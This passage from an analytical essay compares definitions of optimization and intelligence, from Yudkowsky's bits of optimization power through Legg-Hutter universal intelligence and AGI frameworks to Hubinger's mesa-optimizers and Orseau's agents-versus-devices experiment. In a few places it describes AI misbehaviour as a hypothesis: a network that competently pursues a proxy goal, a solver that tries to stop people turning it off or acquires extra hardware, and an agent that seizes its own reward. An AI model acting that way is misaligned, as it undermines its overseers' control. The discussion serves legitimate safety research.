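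The clearest example of how this measure ignores difficulty appears in the comments on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). Suppose one program has to find the number that, added to a given number, makes a given total, and another has to find the true-or-false settings that make a long logical formula true. The first problem needs only subtraction, but nobody knows a method for the second that is fast on every formula. If the answer to each is a string of 1,000 binary digits, and only one string is correct, both programs score 1,000 bits. A pocket calculator would then score the same as a machine that could solve a huge class of problems in science and engineering.

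In reply to Legg, Yudkowsky distinguished how hard a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence the solver uses. Kasparov had to exert himself in every game, while Deep Blue's programmers worked once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Yudkowsky thought Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue, not with the programmers. The reply is consistent, but by making it he concedes Legg's main point that a high score does not show a powerful mind. He had introduced the measure as a way to quantify "the power of a mind or mindlike process", but it isn't enough to quantify the power of a mind. He already had a separate definition of intelligence, which divides optimization power by the resources used.

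The formula has no term for resources. One of Armstrong's commenters complained that a system could therefore get the maximum score by trying every possibility. Armstrong answered that the score already reflects resource use, because it depends on the outcome achieved. If somebody is going to smash an AI in a year, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search that never finishes, it achieves nothing and scores zero. The commenter largely accepted this but pointed out that the same search would get different scores if it were allowed to run for ten minutes or ten years. Armstrong agreed that the score measures a particular system, including its code, hardware and power supply, and that it fails as a measure of an algorithm apart from any machine.

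If the score belongs to the whole physical system, it depends partly on the system's arms and legs. Nominull objected that, by this measure, a man who lost his limbs would become much less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man would become less powerful, and that if he could still shape the world as he wished, he must be very intelligent. Another commenter imagined two identical computers buried on the moon, running the same program, only one of which has enough energy within reach to get itself out. He could not tell whether that energy should count as part of the optimization process.

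One of Altair's commenters tried to separate the mind from the body by changing the baseline to a world where the system's output is replaced with random noise, rather than one where the system is absent. For an AI that acts only through a one-gigabit connection, the baseline is the average outcome over all 2^(10^9) signals it could send in a second. For a human, it is what would happen if random nerve impulses went down the spinal cord. A person who can't raise his arm because of nerve damage would then not score lower for it, since random impulses couldn't raise the arm either.

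This repair to the measure works only up to a point. A patient who can only blink, once for yes and twice for no, scores one bit for a correct answer if random impulses would give each answer half the time. If her illness then leaves her unable to blink, every pattern of impulses leads to the same outcome, and she scores zero however clear her mind is. AlexMennen added that the repair depends on where the injury is, because the measure still penalizes a patient whose paralysis comes from damage inside the brain.

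Altair had considered random output as the baseline and rejected it, partly because forest fires and car factories have no obvious output channel and partly because random output can do great harm. A car with random controls lurches about and hits things, while a car with no abilities stays still, so a random baseline would count staying parked as an achievement. The commenter replied that driving a car with zero intelligence means moving its controls blindly.

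Both have a point, because the two baselines measure different things. Removing the system shows what difference its presence makes, which is what a definition by effects is meant to capture. If its output is randomized instead, the comparison shows how well it chose among its options, which comes close to a definition by quality of choice. Yudkowsky also judged the quality of the choice when outcomes were uncertain. He suggested counting the possible plans with equal or greater expected value, so a plan can rate as excellent even if it fails.

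### Counting how much better

An ordering ranks outcomes but doesn't show how much better one is than another. Armstrong worried that an AI might find a solution ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better, and he did not think such an AI should be feared. A commenter replied that the small improvement would be a fact about the problem. If solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99, then one bit of optimization is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

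A natural way to measure optimization is to score outcomes with a utility function. Utilities represent how an agent would choose between gambles, and their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Only ratios between differences in utility are meaningful. A sensible measure of optimization should therefore stay the same if we multiply every utility by ten or add a hundred to each. mattmacdermott looked for a measure that passes this test and found problems with each candidate.

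His first attempt replaces the default probability of doing at least this well with the fraction of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Each outcome's utility is measured relative to the worst outcome. Changing the utility scale no longer affects the score, but adding an even worse outcome does, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

The second candidate adapts an idea from John Wentworth, who turned utilities into probabilities. Each outcome x gets a probability q(x) proportional to 2^u(x), where u(x) is its utility. An ideal code for messages about the outcomes would use −log₂ q(x) bits for each, which equals a constant minus u(x). Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing expected message length. This is correct and rather elegant, but as a measure of optimization it only renames the units. If a win at chess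 has a utility of 1 and a loss 0, winning counts for one more bit than losing, and if the win is assigned a utility of 100 instead, it counts for 100 more bits.

Altair had the same problem in 2012, when he tried to define optimization power as the rate at which expected utility rises. He also wanted constant power to produce exponential growth, as it would in a system that reinvests its gains, which requires utility to have a true zero. He suggested that having no resources might be the zero. A commenter told him to keep the definition simple and use the plain rate of change.

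Other commenters offered measures that do not change with the scale. One is the number of standard deviations by which the result exceeds the default average. Another is the fraction of the distance from the default average to the best possible outcome that the result covers, so reaching the best outcome scores 1. Neither measure is in bits, and both still need a baseline.

Optimization processes in general may not need utilities. An agent that has to choose between a 70 per cent chance of something good and a 60 per cent chance of something better must know how much better the second thing is. A commenter pointed out that natural selection makes no such choice, since it produces mutations and some of the carriers die. He thought that moving up an ordering of outcomes was enough for optimization, and that only agents needed utilities. If he is right, the original formula can leave utilities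 out, but the problem with its baseline remains.

### Recovery from disturbance

Alex Flint tried to do without a baseline in *The ground of optimization*. Yudkowsky's measure starts from an outcome and asks how improbable it was. Flint starts from a whole physical system and asks what happens when somebody interferes with it. An optimizing system, on his definition, has three features:

- a broad set of starting states, the basin of attraction, from any of which the system will move towards its target;
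- a target set of states that is small compared with the basin;
- a tendency to keep moving towards the same target set after a disturbance.

A heated room with a thermostat qualifies as an optimizing system. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the temperature drops and then returns to the thermostat's target range, even if an unheated room would often be in that range by luck. Moving the ship distinguishes a homing torpedo from an ordinary one in the same way, and Flint in effect turns that test into a definition.

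One of his examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is the answer. At x = 1 the slope is −4, and the program moves a thousandth of that in the downhill direction, to 1.004. It repeats this process until it reaches 1.41421356. If someone changes the estimate to 3 partway through, the program continues from 3 and reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or return nonsense if someone changed a variable while they were running.

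Flint writes that the program recovers from any number one might put in, but the code he prints does not. From −1 it converges to minus the square root of two, at 0 it stops at once, and from 100 the steps overshoot so badly that the estimates diverge. The program does have a basin, but it is much smaller than he describes. His general account allows for this, since he says that every basin has an edge and that a system pushed past it "dies".

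His other example is a tree. The basin contains every arrangement of soil, air and matter that includes a living tree or a viable seed, and the target set contains the arrangements in which the tree is fully grown. If someone moves the soil, strips the leaves or cuts off a branch, the tree will still grow towards full size, though perhaps in a different shape. A tree cut at the base may put up a new trunk. The tree has no separate part that optimizes the rest. Its DNA doesn't fill that role, because it does nothing without the machinery of the cell, and damaging it in a few cells hardly affects the tree. By contrast, when a robot moves a vase, the robot is clearly the engine of optimization and the vase is the object, and changing a few memory cells in the robot can change where the vase ends up.

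Optimization in this sense comes in degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom if someone nudges it, but a fence across the slope will stop it. A robot built to get the ball to the bottom will move it past the fence. Flint measures the strength of optimization by the number and size of the disturbances a system can absorb, so the valley with the robot optimizes more strongly than the valley alone. It is also more fragile in one respect, because many small changes would break the robot. Billiard balls and satellites do not count as optimizing systems, because after a push neither returns to where it was heading.

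Researchers still have to decide where the system ends, which starting states to include and which disturbances to try. These choices affect the result much as the choice of baseline did in Yudkowsky's measure, but they are easier to defend. Researchers can make most of the disturbances and watch what happens, whereas nobody can observe how the world would have gone without a system that was in it.

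A critical reviewer in the comments argued that the definition is close to what mathematicians already call an attractor, a connection Flint had acknowledged. The reviewer also argued that it is far too broad to mark off the risks of AI, since it covers bacteria, which tend towards infection, and runaway global warming, which tends towards heat. The reviewer thought that an agent must also be able to learn, meaning that it can steer towards its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. This breadth is no objection to "optimization process" as Yudkowsky used it, but it does make "this is an optimizing system" a weak premise for a warning.

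Later formal work makes fewer assumptions. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, uses only two orderings, one of a system's states and one of moments in time. A system optimizes when its state moves up the first ordering as time passes, so the ball rolling down its hill still counts. A theorem proved from so few assumptions will apply to almost any system, but the orderings alone usually cannot show which of two systems optimizes more strongly. According to the page, that comparison would typically require adding a probability measure or a utility function, which brings back the choices that troubled Altair and mattmacdermott.

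### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) criticizes a family of definitions by effects. These definitions say that a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be if the system were missing or its parts were scrambled. A bottle cap qualifies because it keeps in water that might otherwise spill. Half a litre of water contains about 1.7 × 10^25 molecules. If each would otherwise have an even chance of being inside or outside the bottle, Yudkowsky's formula credits the cap with one bit of optimization per molecule, which is more than any chess player could achieve in a lifetime.

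Flint's definition excludes the cap. The water stays in only if it was in already, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If someone tips a little water onto the table, the cap does not put it back, whereas a bilge pump in a leaky boat throws out the water that gets in. This reply seems successful, and it explains why the cap looked wrong as an example of an optimizer, since the cap prevents spills but does not reverse them.

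Filan's other case is the liver of a person working to make money. The person would earn nothing without a liver, so the liver passes the test as an optimizer for income. But a part can be necessary for a result without optimizing for it, as a fuel pump is for a car's motion. Flint answers that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and that there may be no answer to which part does the optimizing. Similarly, it makes little sense to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

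This avoids the absurd conclusion, but as with Yudkowsky's nuclear power plant, we cannot use a definition that applies only to whole systems to determine whether one component, such as a computer program in a large company, is responsible for what the company achieves. People who ask whether an AI is an optimizer usually mean the component.

Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* argues that the same family of definitions also leaves out things that do optimize. It borrows a kind of case from the philosophy of free will, in which someone chooses to do something, but a hidden mechanism would have made them do it if they had wavered. To apply this to the thermostat, suppose a second one will take over if the first fails. The first controls the boiler all winter, but the room would have been just as comfortable without it, so it scores zero bits. The second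 never switches on, so it also scores zero. Without both, the room would be cold, so together they score the full 3.7 bits.

Filan later wrote that he still endorsed the bottle-cap essay, and that it expressed his view of agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. He had wanted a definition of an optimizer because a programmer may train a network to score highly in some environment without realizing that the network has itself become an optimizer. Its goal may differ from the score, even if the two have coincided so far. Another network might have learned fixed habits that produce the same behaviour. As long as conditions stay as they were in training, the two networks have the same effects, and therefore the same number of bits of optimization.

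## Defining intelligence by quality of choice or by internal process

One can tell Filan's two networks apart by asking how well each would choose in environments unlike those it was trained in, or by looking at how each computes its choices.

### Expected reward across many environments

The best-known mathematical definition by quality of choice comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condensed experts' definitions into one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives signals and sends actions back. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the rewards from any one environment total at most 1.

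In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a guess of one is right half the time and a guess of two is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count of the results will eventually change the guess.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is a sum over every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

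Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Suppose there were only two environments, with weights 2^(−3) and 2^(−5), or 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. An agent with expected rewards of 0.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.094. The second agent has the higher unweighted average (0.75 against 0.55), but it ranks lower because it does best in the environment with the smaller weight.

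This weighting penalizes specialists. Deep Blue would earn a high reward in chess, but describing the rules of chess takes a fairly long program, so chess gets little weight, and Deep Blue would earn little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards. Nine times out of ten, this learner takes the action with the best record so far, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it would learn some regularity in most environments.

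Legg and Hutter's banknote example shows most clearly that they define intelligence by quality of choice. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering yes every time, but this questioner shoots people who say yes to the thirteenth. A player not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew. Their formula handles such cases by taking a weighted average. A game that always pays out gets more weight than one with a lethal exception at the thirteenth note, because its description is shorter.

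The formula does not restrict how the agent makes its choices. In another of their games, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb, which earns nothing, and then slide down for sixteen times the resting reward. An agent that looks only one turn ahead always rests, apart from an occasional random climb, while one that looks two turns ahead climbs. But a table with "climb" already written in it would score as well as the agent that planned. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They reply to Block's lookup machine that they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, because what matters in practice is how well it works.

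### How far the measure depends on the outside

Universal intelligence isn't purely a measure of the agent, since reward reaches the agent through an environment. Deep Blue's score stays the same if the operator who moves its pieces walks away, because the score sums over all possible environments, not just the current one. If somebody cuts the cable that carries its moves out of the cabinet, the effect on the score depends on what counts as the agent. The program is unchanged and keeps its score, but the cabinet now sends nothing to any environment, so it scores no better than a box that could never send moves. The same question about boundaries came up with the patient whose nerves no longer carried her answers.

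Legg and Hutter allow that something might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without having an objective or any wish to affect its surroundings. They set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. Their definition therefore doesn't count Dmytry's brick with a society inside it as intelligent.

They also concede that people's rewards come from something internal that interprets events as good or bad, not from the universe itself, so a more accurate framework would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system. They put the goal system in the environment for simplicity and to keep it out of the agent's control. A perfect agent that controlled its own reward would give itself the maximum reward, much as a person might take drugs.

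A more practical drawback of the formula is that no program can compute K exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a version that could serve as a test, and acknowledged that building one was not straightforward. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is also impossible to build. It would weigh every environment consistent with its experience and choose the action with the highest expected future reward.

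The choice of programming language is a more awkward problem, since program lengths depend on it. Changing the language multiplies each weight by a factor that stays within fixed limits, but this can still change rankings. If another language swapped the weights of the two environments in the example above, the first agent would score about 0.053 and the second about 0.141, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple languages, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution.

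*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. The objection seems fair. Preferring simple hypotheses is sensible when we have to guess, but it doesn't follow that we most want a machine to do well in simple environments. The Legg-Hutter measure is still used as an ideal, if not as a test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, defines progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score.

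### Counting what the result cost

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computational resources out of their definition. They thought a limit on computation was either superfluous, because every real machine has limits, or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

Yudkowsky took the other side. His full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires breadth as well as good results for the resources used. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. In a follow-up essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he looked for similar definitions among Legg's 71. He dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as black boxes with human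 parts inside, but found those from AI researchers more useful. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, had defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing optimization power by resources, as Yudkowsky proposed, made little sense, and he seems to have been right. For example, a program that guesses at random and keeps its best guess will typically land in about the top thousandth of the possibilities after a thousand guesses, which is 10 bits of optimization, and will reach about 20 bits after a million guesses. The longer run produces twice the bits with a thousand times the work, so this measure rates the same program as 500 times less intelligent when it runs longer. Hanson proposed describing how output changes as each input changes, as economists do for a factory, and he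 thought the hard part would be deciding which inputs count as intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that economists can measure outputs in money, whereas an AI may have to judge the value of a hypothesis or a new drug for itself.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the French computer scientist François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. He measured this efficiency against information, not electricity. He did not equate intelligence with skill at any one task because a programmer can write that skill in, or a developer can supply unlimited practice. If one program needs a hundred games to reach a certain standard at chess and another needs a hundred million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent, other things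 being equal, even if they then play equally well. Legg and Hutter's formula also favors fast learning, though indirectly, since an agent that learns sooner has more turns left in which to collect reward.

To apply an efficiency definition, an examiner has to know how much memory, time or training a system used, but not what computation it performed. This information is enough to exclude Block's machine. But efficiency definitions give odd results when used to judge danger, because they rank a machine that needs a huge amount of electricity to do something terrible below a more economical machine that can't do it at all.

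### Definitions of human-level AI

Much of the recent work on defining capable systems concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across the whole range of mental tasks. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an influential scheme whose first principle is to define AGI by its capabilities, not the processes behind them. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, they also decided not to require deployment, since legal, ethical or safety concerns might prevent people from deploying a capable system. These two principles exclude definitions by internal process and by effects on the world, which leaves quality of choice.

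The scheme rates systems on both generality and performance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe performance levels that run from "emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman", better than everyone. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, ranks at the 99th percentile, but only as a narrow system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing and proposed five levels of generality.

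Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same principle. It lists ten cognitive faculties, such as attention, memory and reasoning, and describes the list as focused on what a system accomplishes, "not on how it does so". It proposes giving the same unpublished tasks to a system and a representative sample of adults with a secondary education, then reporting the share of people the system beats on each faculty. Legg is a co-author, and the framework resembles his earlier formula, with human test-takers in place of program lengths. The framework treats a system's tendencies, including its willingness to take risks, as a separate matter that needs its own tests.

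Anyone using the framework must also decide what to test. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools and its harness (the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts). They admit that, under this approach, the same model becomes more intelligent when the software around it improves, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

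*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Ten broad abilities each count for 10 per cent of the score. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built up from a century of human test results. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

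This too is mainly a definition by quality of choice. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors", and they reject definitions by economic effect. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly agreed to count an AI as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent.

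But Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the ability itself, not just whether it performs well. They describe "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may get by if its users give it an enormous document at the start of every session. Judged only by finished work, this is as good as remembering until the documents grow too long. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore test many narrow abilities separately. These tests still measure behaviour, but they choose them based on a theory about what underlies it.

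In 2007 Legg and Hutter had already objected to testing machines this way. Human intelligence tests assume that the person taking them is not a bundle of special-purpose programs for answering test questions, but a machine might be one. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this objection by specifying tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can rephrase a question or invent a new one.

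Adding up the marks can also hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory would score 90 per cent, though Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would be badly impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the sum with a family of averages that penalize unevenness to different degrees, including the geometric mean, under which that system would score zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted, which matters to anyone worried about what machines will do unprompted.

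Yudkowsky has moved some way in this direction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it, where steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Finding those actions is a matter of choice, although "steering" sounds like an effect. Dmytry had defined intelligence in nearly the same terms when he argued against "optimization process".

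### Search for a represented objective

None of these definitions distinguishes between two systems that choose equally well by different means. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, wanted a definition that would. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. They attribute the optimization in Filan's bottle cap example to the person who designed the cap.

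The same distinction applies to neural networks, the trained systems behind most modern AI. Programmers write a training algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a network's millions of internal numbers to improve the network's score on some task. The algorithm is an optimizer on this definition because it searches through possible networks. The finished network usually doesn't have to be one. For example, a network that labels photographs may do no optimization itself, even though it took a great deal of optimization to produce.

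Filan worried about a network that has itself become an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"). Its objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, rather than one that somebody chose.

They illustrate the danger with a maze. Suppose the programmers reward a network for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes is red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will behave identically in those mazes. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, the first will go to a door, and the second will go just as competently to the furniture.

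They look inside the network because a searching network's behaviour in new conditions should follow the objective it searches with, so anyone who could read that objective could predict the behaviour in advance. Someone who only watches the network has to think of testing it with blue doors first. Like moving the ship, this test works well if the examiner happens to vary the right thing, but for a capable network in the open world, a very large number of things might vary.

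A second reason concerns the trivial goals that troubled Taylor, Roko and Shane. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system uses in its search from its behavioural objective, which is what an observer would infer from its behaviour. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, to act exactly like a brick, but knowing this doesn't help an observer predict anything new. Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that really searches to have a more useful behavioural objective.

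Much of the argument depends on that expectation. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks learn to search without being designed to.

### Solving a problem and steering an environment

In *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), Joar Skalse distinguished two meanings of the word. A system may be an optimizer because it solves a computational optimization problem, or because it pushes its environment in some direction. He gave an example of a system that fits only the first meaning and another that fits only the second.

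A linear-program solver runs an optimization algorithm to find the best solution to a certain type of problem, such as how many tables and chairs a workshop should make to earn the most from a limited supply of timber and labour. It may be extremely good at this, but if somebody connected its output to a robot's motors, we would have no reason to expect the robot to change the room in any particular direction unless the connection was cleverly designed.

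A simple tabular learner, like the one Legg and Hutter ranked above Deep Blue, is the opposite case. As its table fills up, it pushes its environment more reliably towards whatever brings reward, but Skalse holds that it runs no internal optimization algorithm. He suggested calling systems that push their environment "consequentialist" or "goal-directed", and used the distinction to criticize an argument of Bostrom's.

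Some commenters denied that the distinction holds. One argued that a solver runs on a physical computer, so it is always rearranging matter in its surroundings, and only engineering keeps the effects inside the computer. Skalse had anticipated this objection by comparing a computer that solves very large linear programs with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first might well be the better solver, so the difference between them is not one of power.

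Another commenter found a case in which a solver can become a system that steers the world. Suppose an optimizer tries to speed up its own work by choosing whichever program will deliver the answer soonest. That might be a program that somehow gets extra hardware delivered and plugged in. The same commenter noted that this outside help wouldn't improve a program's rank if the optimizer ranked programs by a fixed formula for their running time, and not by when the answer really arrives. Whether a solver becomes such a system therefore depends on what its score measures, and not only on how powerful it is.

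The AI researcher Abram Demski thought Skalse was describing nearly the same thing as his own, somewhat broader distinction between selection and control. A selection process can try a candidate, see how good it is, discard it and try another, as an engineer does when testing wing shapes in a simulator. Natural selection also works this way, though its trials are real organisms. A control process gets only one run, and every action it takes has real consequences, as when a pilot lands in a crosswind. A thermostat is also a control process, because it can't undo its heating and try again.

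One system can do both selection and control. Deep Blue's search is selection, because it can try moves internally and take them back, but its play is control, because it can't take back a move on the board. The search helps it play because it has an accurate model of chess. Demski complained that computer scientists often confuse selection with control when they design a method for control, test it in a simulator and then make improvements that only work because the simulator can be reset. For example, a robot that learned to pour tea by keeping the best of ten attempts would be of limited use in a kitchen, where it can't undo a bad pour.

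The distinction between selection and control also affects how to measure optimization. Selection has a real set of candidates, so one can calculate what share of them is as good as the one selected. In control, nobody sees the alternatives, which caused most of the problems with baselines.

### Whether a definition should look inside

One commenter replying to Skalse used "optimizer" for a system that runs a search, and "agent" for an optimizer that searches over what to do next. The commenter, who had generally found mechanistic definitions more useful, preferred "mechanistic definitions over behavioral definitions" but acknowledged that Skalse's idea of pushing the environment was useful too.

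There is a good argument for this preference beyond the maze. The same commenter pointed out that a solver on its own will not usually turn into a system that steers, but a training algorithm keeps modifying a network from outside, and could turn one that merely searches into one that steers. An examiner who knew that the network contained a search would have some warning of this. Even without steering, a network whose search has the wrong objective can keep its abilities in new conditions while failing to pursue its intended goal.

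The tabular learner counts against the preference. Skalse classed it as having no internal optimization, though picking the best-scoring entry in a row of the table looks like a very small search. Suppose that after learning has finished, an engineer deletes every entry except the best-scoring one in each row. The learner now has nothing to compare, so any search there was has gone, but it will behave exactly as before, including doing any damage it would have done. A definition that requires search would either exclude both versions or include only the first, even though the difference between them affects nobody.

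It is also unclear what "explicitly represented" means for a network. In a chess program, one can point to the lines of code that score a position. A network's objective, if it has one, is spread over parameters that nobody wrote, and careful people might disagree about whether it is there. Behavioural definitions are also vague, but anyone can run a system to check whether it meets them.

Skalse's learner suggests that a system's internal process matters mostly as evidence of how it will behave. If two systems would act alike in all circumstances, someone worried about their effects has no reason to treat them differently, and Legg and Hutter are right to ignore how they work inside. But nobody can observe a system in all circumstances, and its internal process may be the best available guide to what it would do in those that have not arisen. This is a reason to examine the process, but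 not to include it in the definition of a powerful optimizer. Only someone who, like Block, thinks intelligence is a kind of processing would have to include it in the definition of intelligence.

The three kinds of definition again give different results for Skalse's two examples, a thermostat and natural selection. Both fail the internal test. The thermostat contains a target, the position of its dial, but does not compare candidates. Natural selection compares huge numbers of candidates without containing a target. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimizer that produced human brains, but they offer this as an analogy that would not hold up under close scrutiny. Judged by quality of choice, the thermostat chooses correctly, but only between on and off, which is one bit at a time by Ashby's measure.

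| System | By effects | By quality of choice | By internal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-program solver, with nobody using its answers | Does not count | Counts, for one type of problem | Counts |
| Tabular learner | Counts | Counts | Does not count, unless comparing the entries in a row is a search |
| Thermostat | Counts | Barely counts | Does not count |
| Natural selection | Counts | Doubtful | Does not count |

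## Experiments that infer goals from behaviour

Someone who watched Skalse's tabular learner for long enough would probably say that it wants its reward, even though it may contain neither a search nor a represented goal. For Dennett, such a claim is true to the extent that it helps predict what the system does. His "intentional stance" is the method of treating a system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what an agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. The alternative is the "physical stance", the method of predicting what a system will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

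*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of a stone, a thermostat and a Go program. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat if the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves for a given position, plays well even without the tree search that AlphaGo normally uses to look ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

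So the policy network passes Dennett's test without any sign of the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer. Anyone can use the short description to predict that the network will usually beat a weaker player, but only someone who is good at Go could use it to guess the next move.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between the two stances into a calculation. A device, in their terms, is a rule that maps what a system has observed and done so far to its next output. An agent is a goal together with a policy that pursues it, more or less reliably. They take a large collection of each, give every member a weight, and work out how probable the observed behaviour is on the weighted average of each collection. They start by treating "agent" and "device" as equally likely, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in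 the light of evidence, reduces to this:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) ÷ [P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices)]

The experiment used a triangle that moves around a small maze containing four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). If the triangle is a device, its next move depends only on what is in the cell ahead and on its last move. There are 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion different rules. If the triangle is an agent, it is trying to reach one of the four balloons, and the calculation allows for every degree of reliability in reaching it.

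In one trial the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. Its path had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 under the agent descriptions and about 1 in 77 million under the device descriptions, so "agent" was roughly 940 times as probable as "device". The table gives each result as a surprise, the natural logarithm of one over the probability, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The description with less surprise fits better.

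| What the triangle did | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
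| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

Most of these results agree with common sense. The slow trip to the blue balloon still counts as the behaviour of an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple rule would be unlikely to get there. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" describes the wall-follower better than saying that it wants to avoid walls.

The last two rows show how much the result depends on the observer's hypotheses. For the triangle that switched goals, the calculation used agents that occasionally do so. With agents that keep one goal throughout, the surprise rises from 30.3 to 92.1, and the same path looks like a device's. For the random walk, guessing each of the four moves with equal probability gives a surprise of 138.6, which is lower than with either collection of hypotheses. The calculation assumes that one of the two explanations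 is right, so the 0.08 means only that "agent" was the worse of two poor ones.

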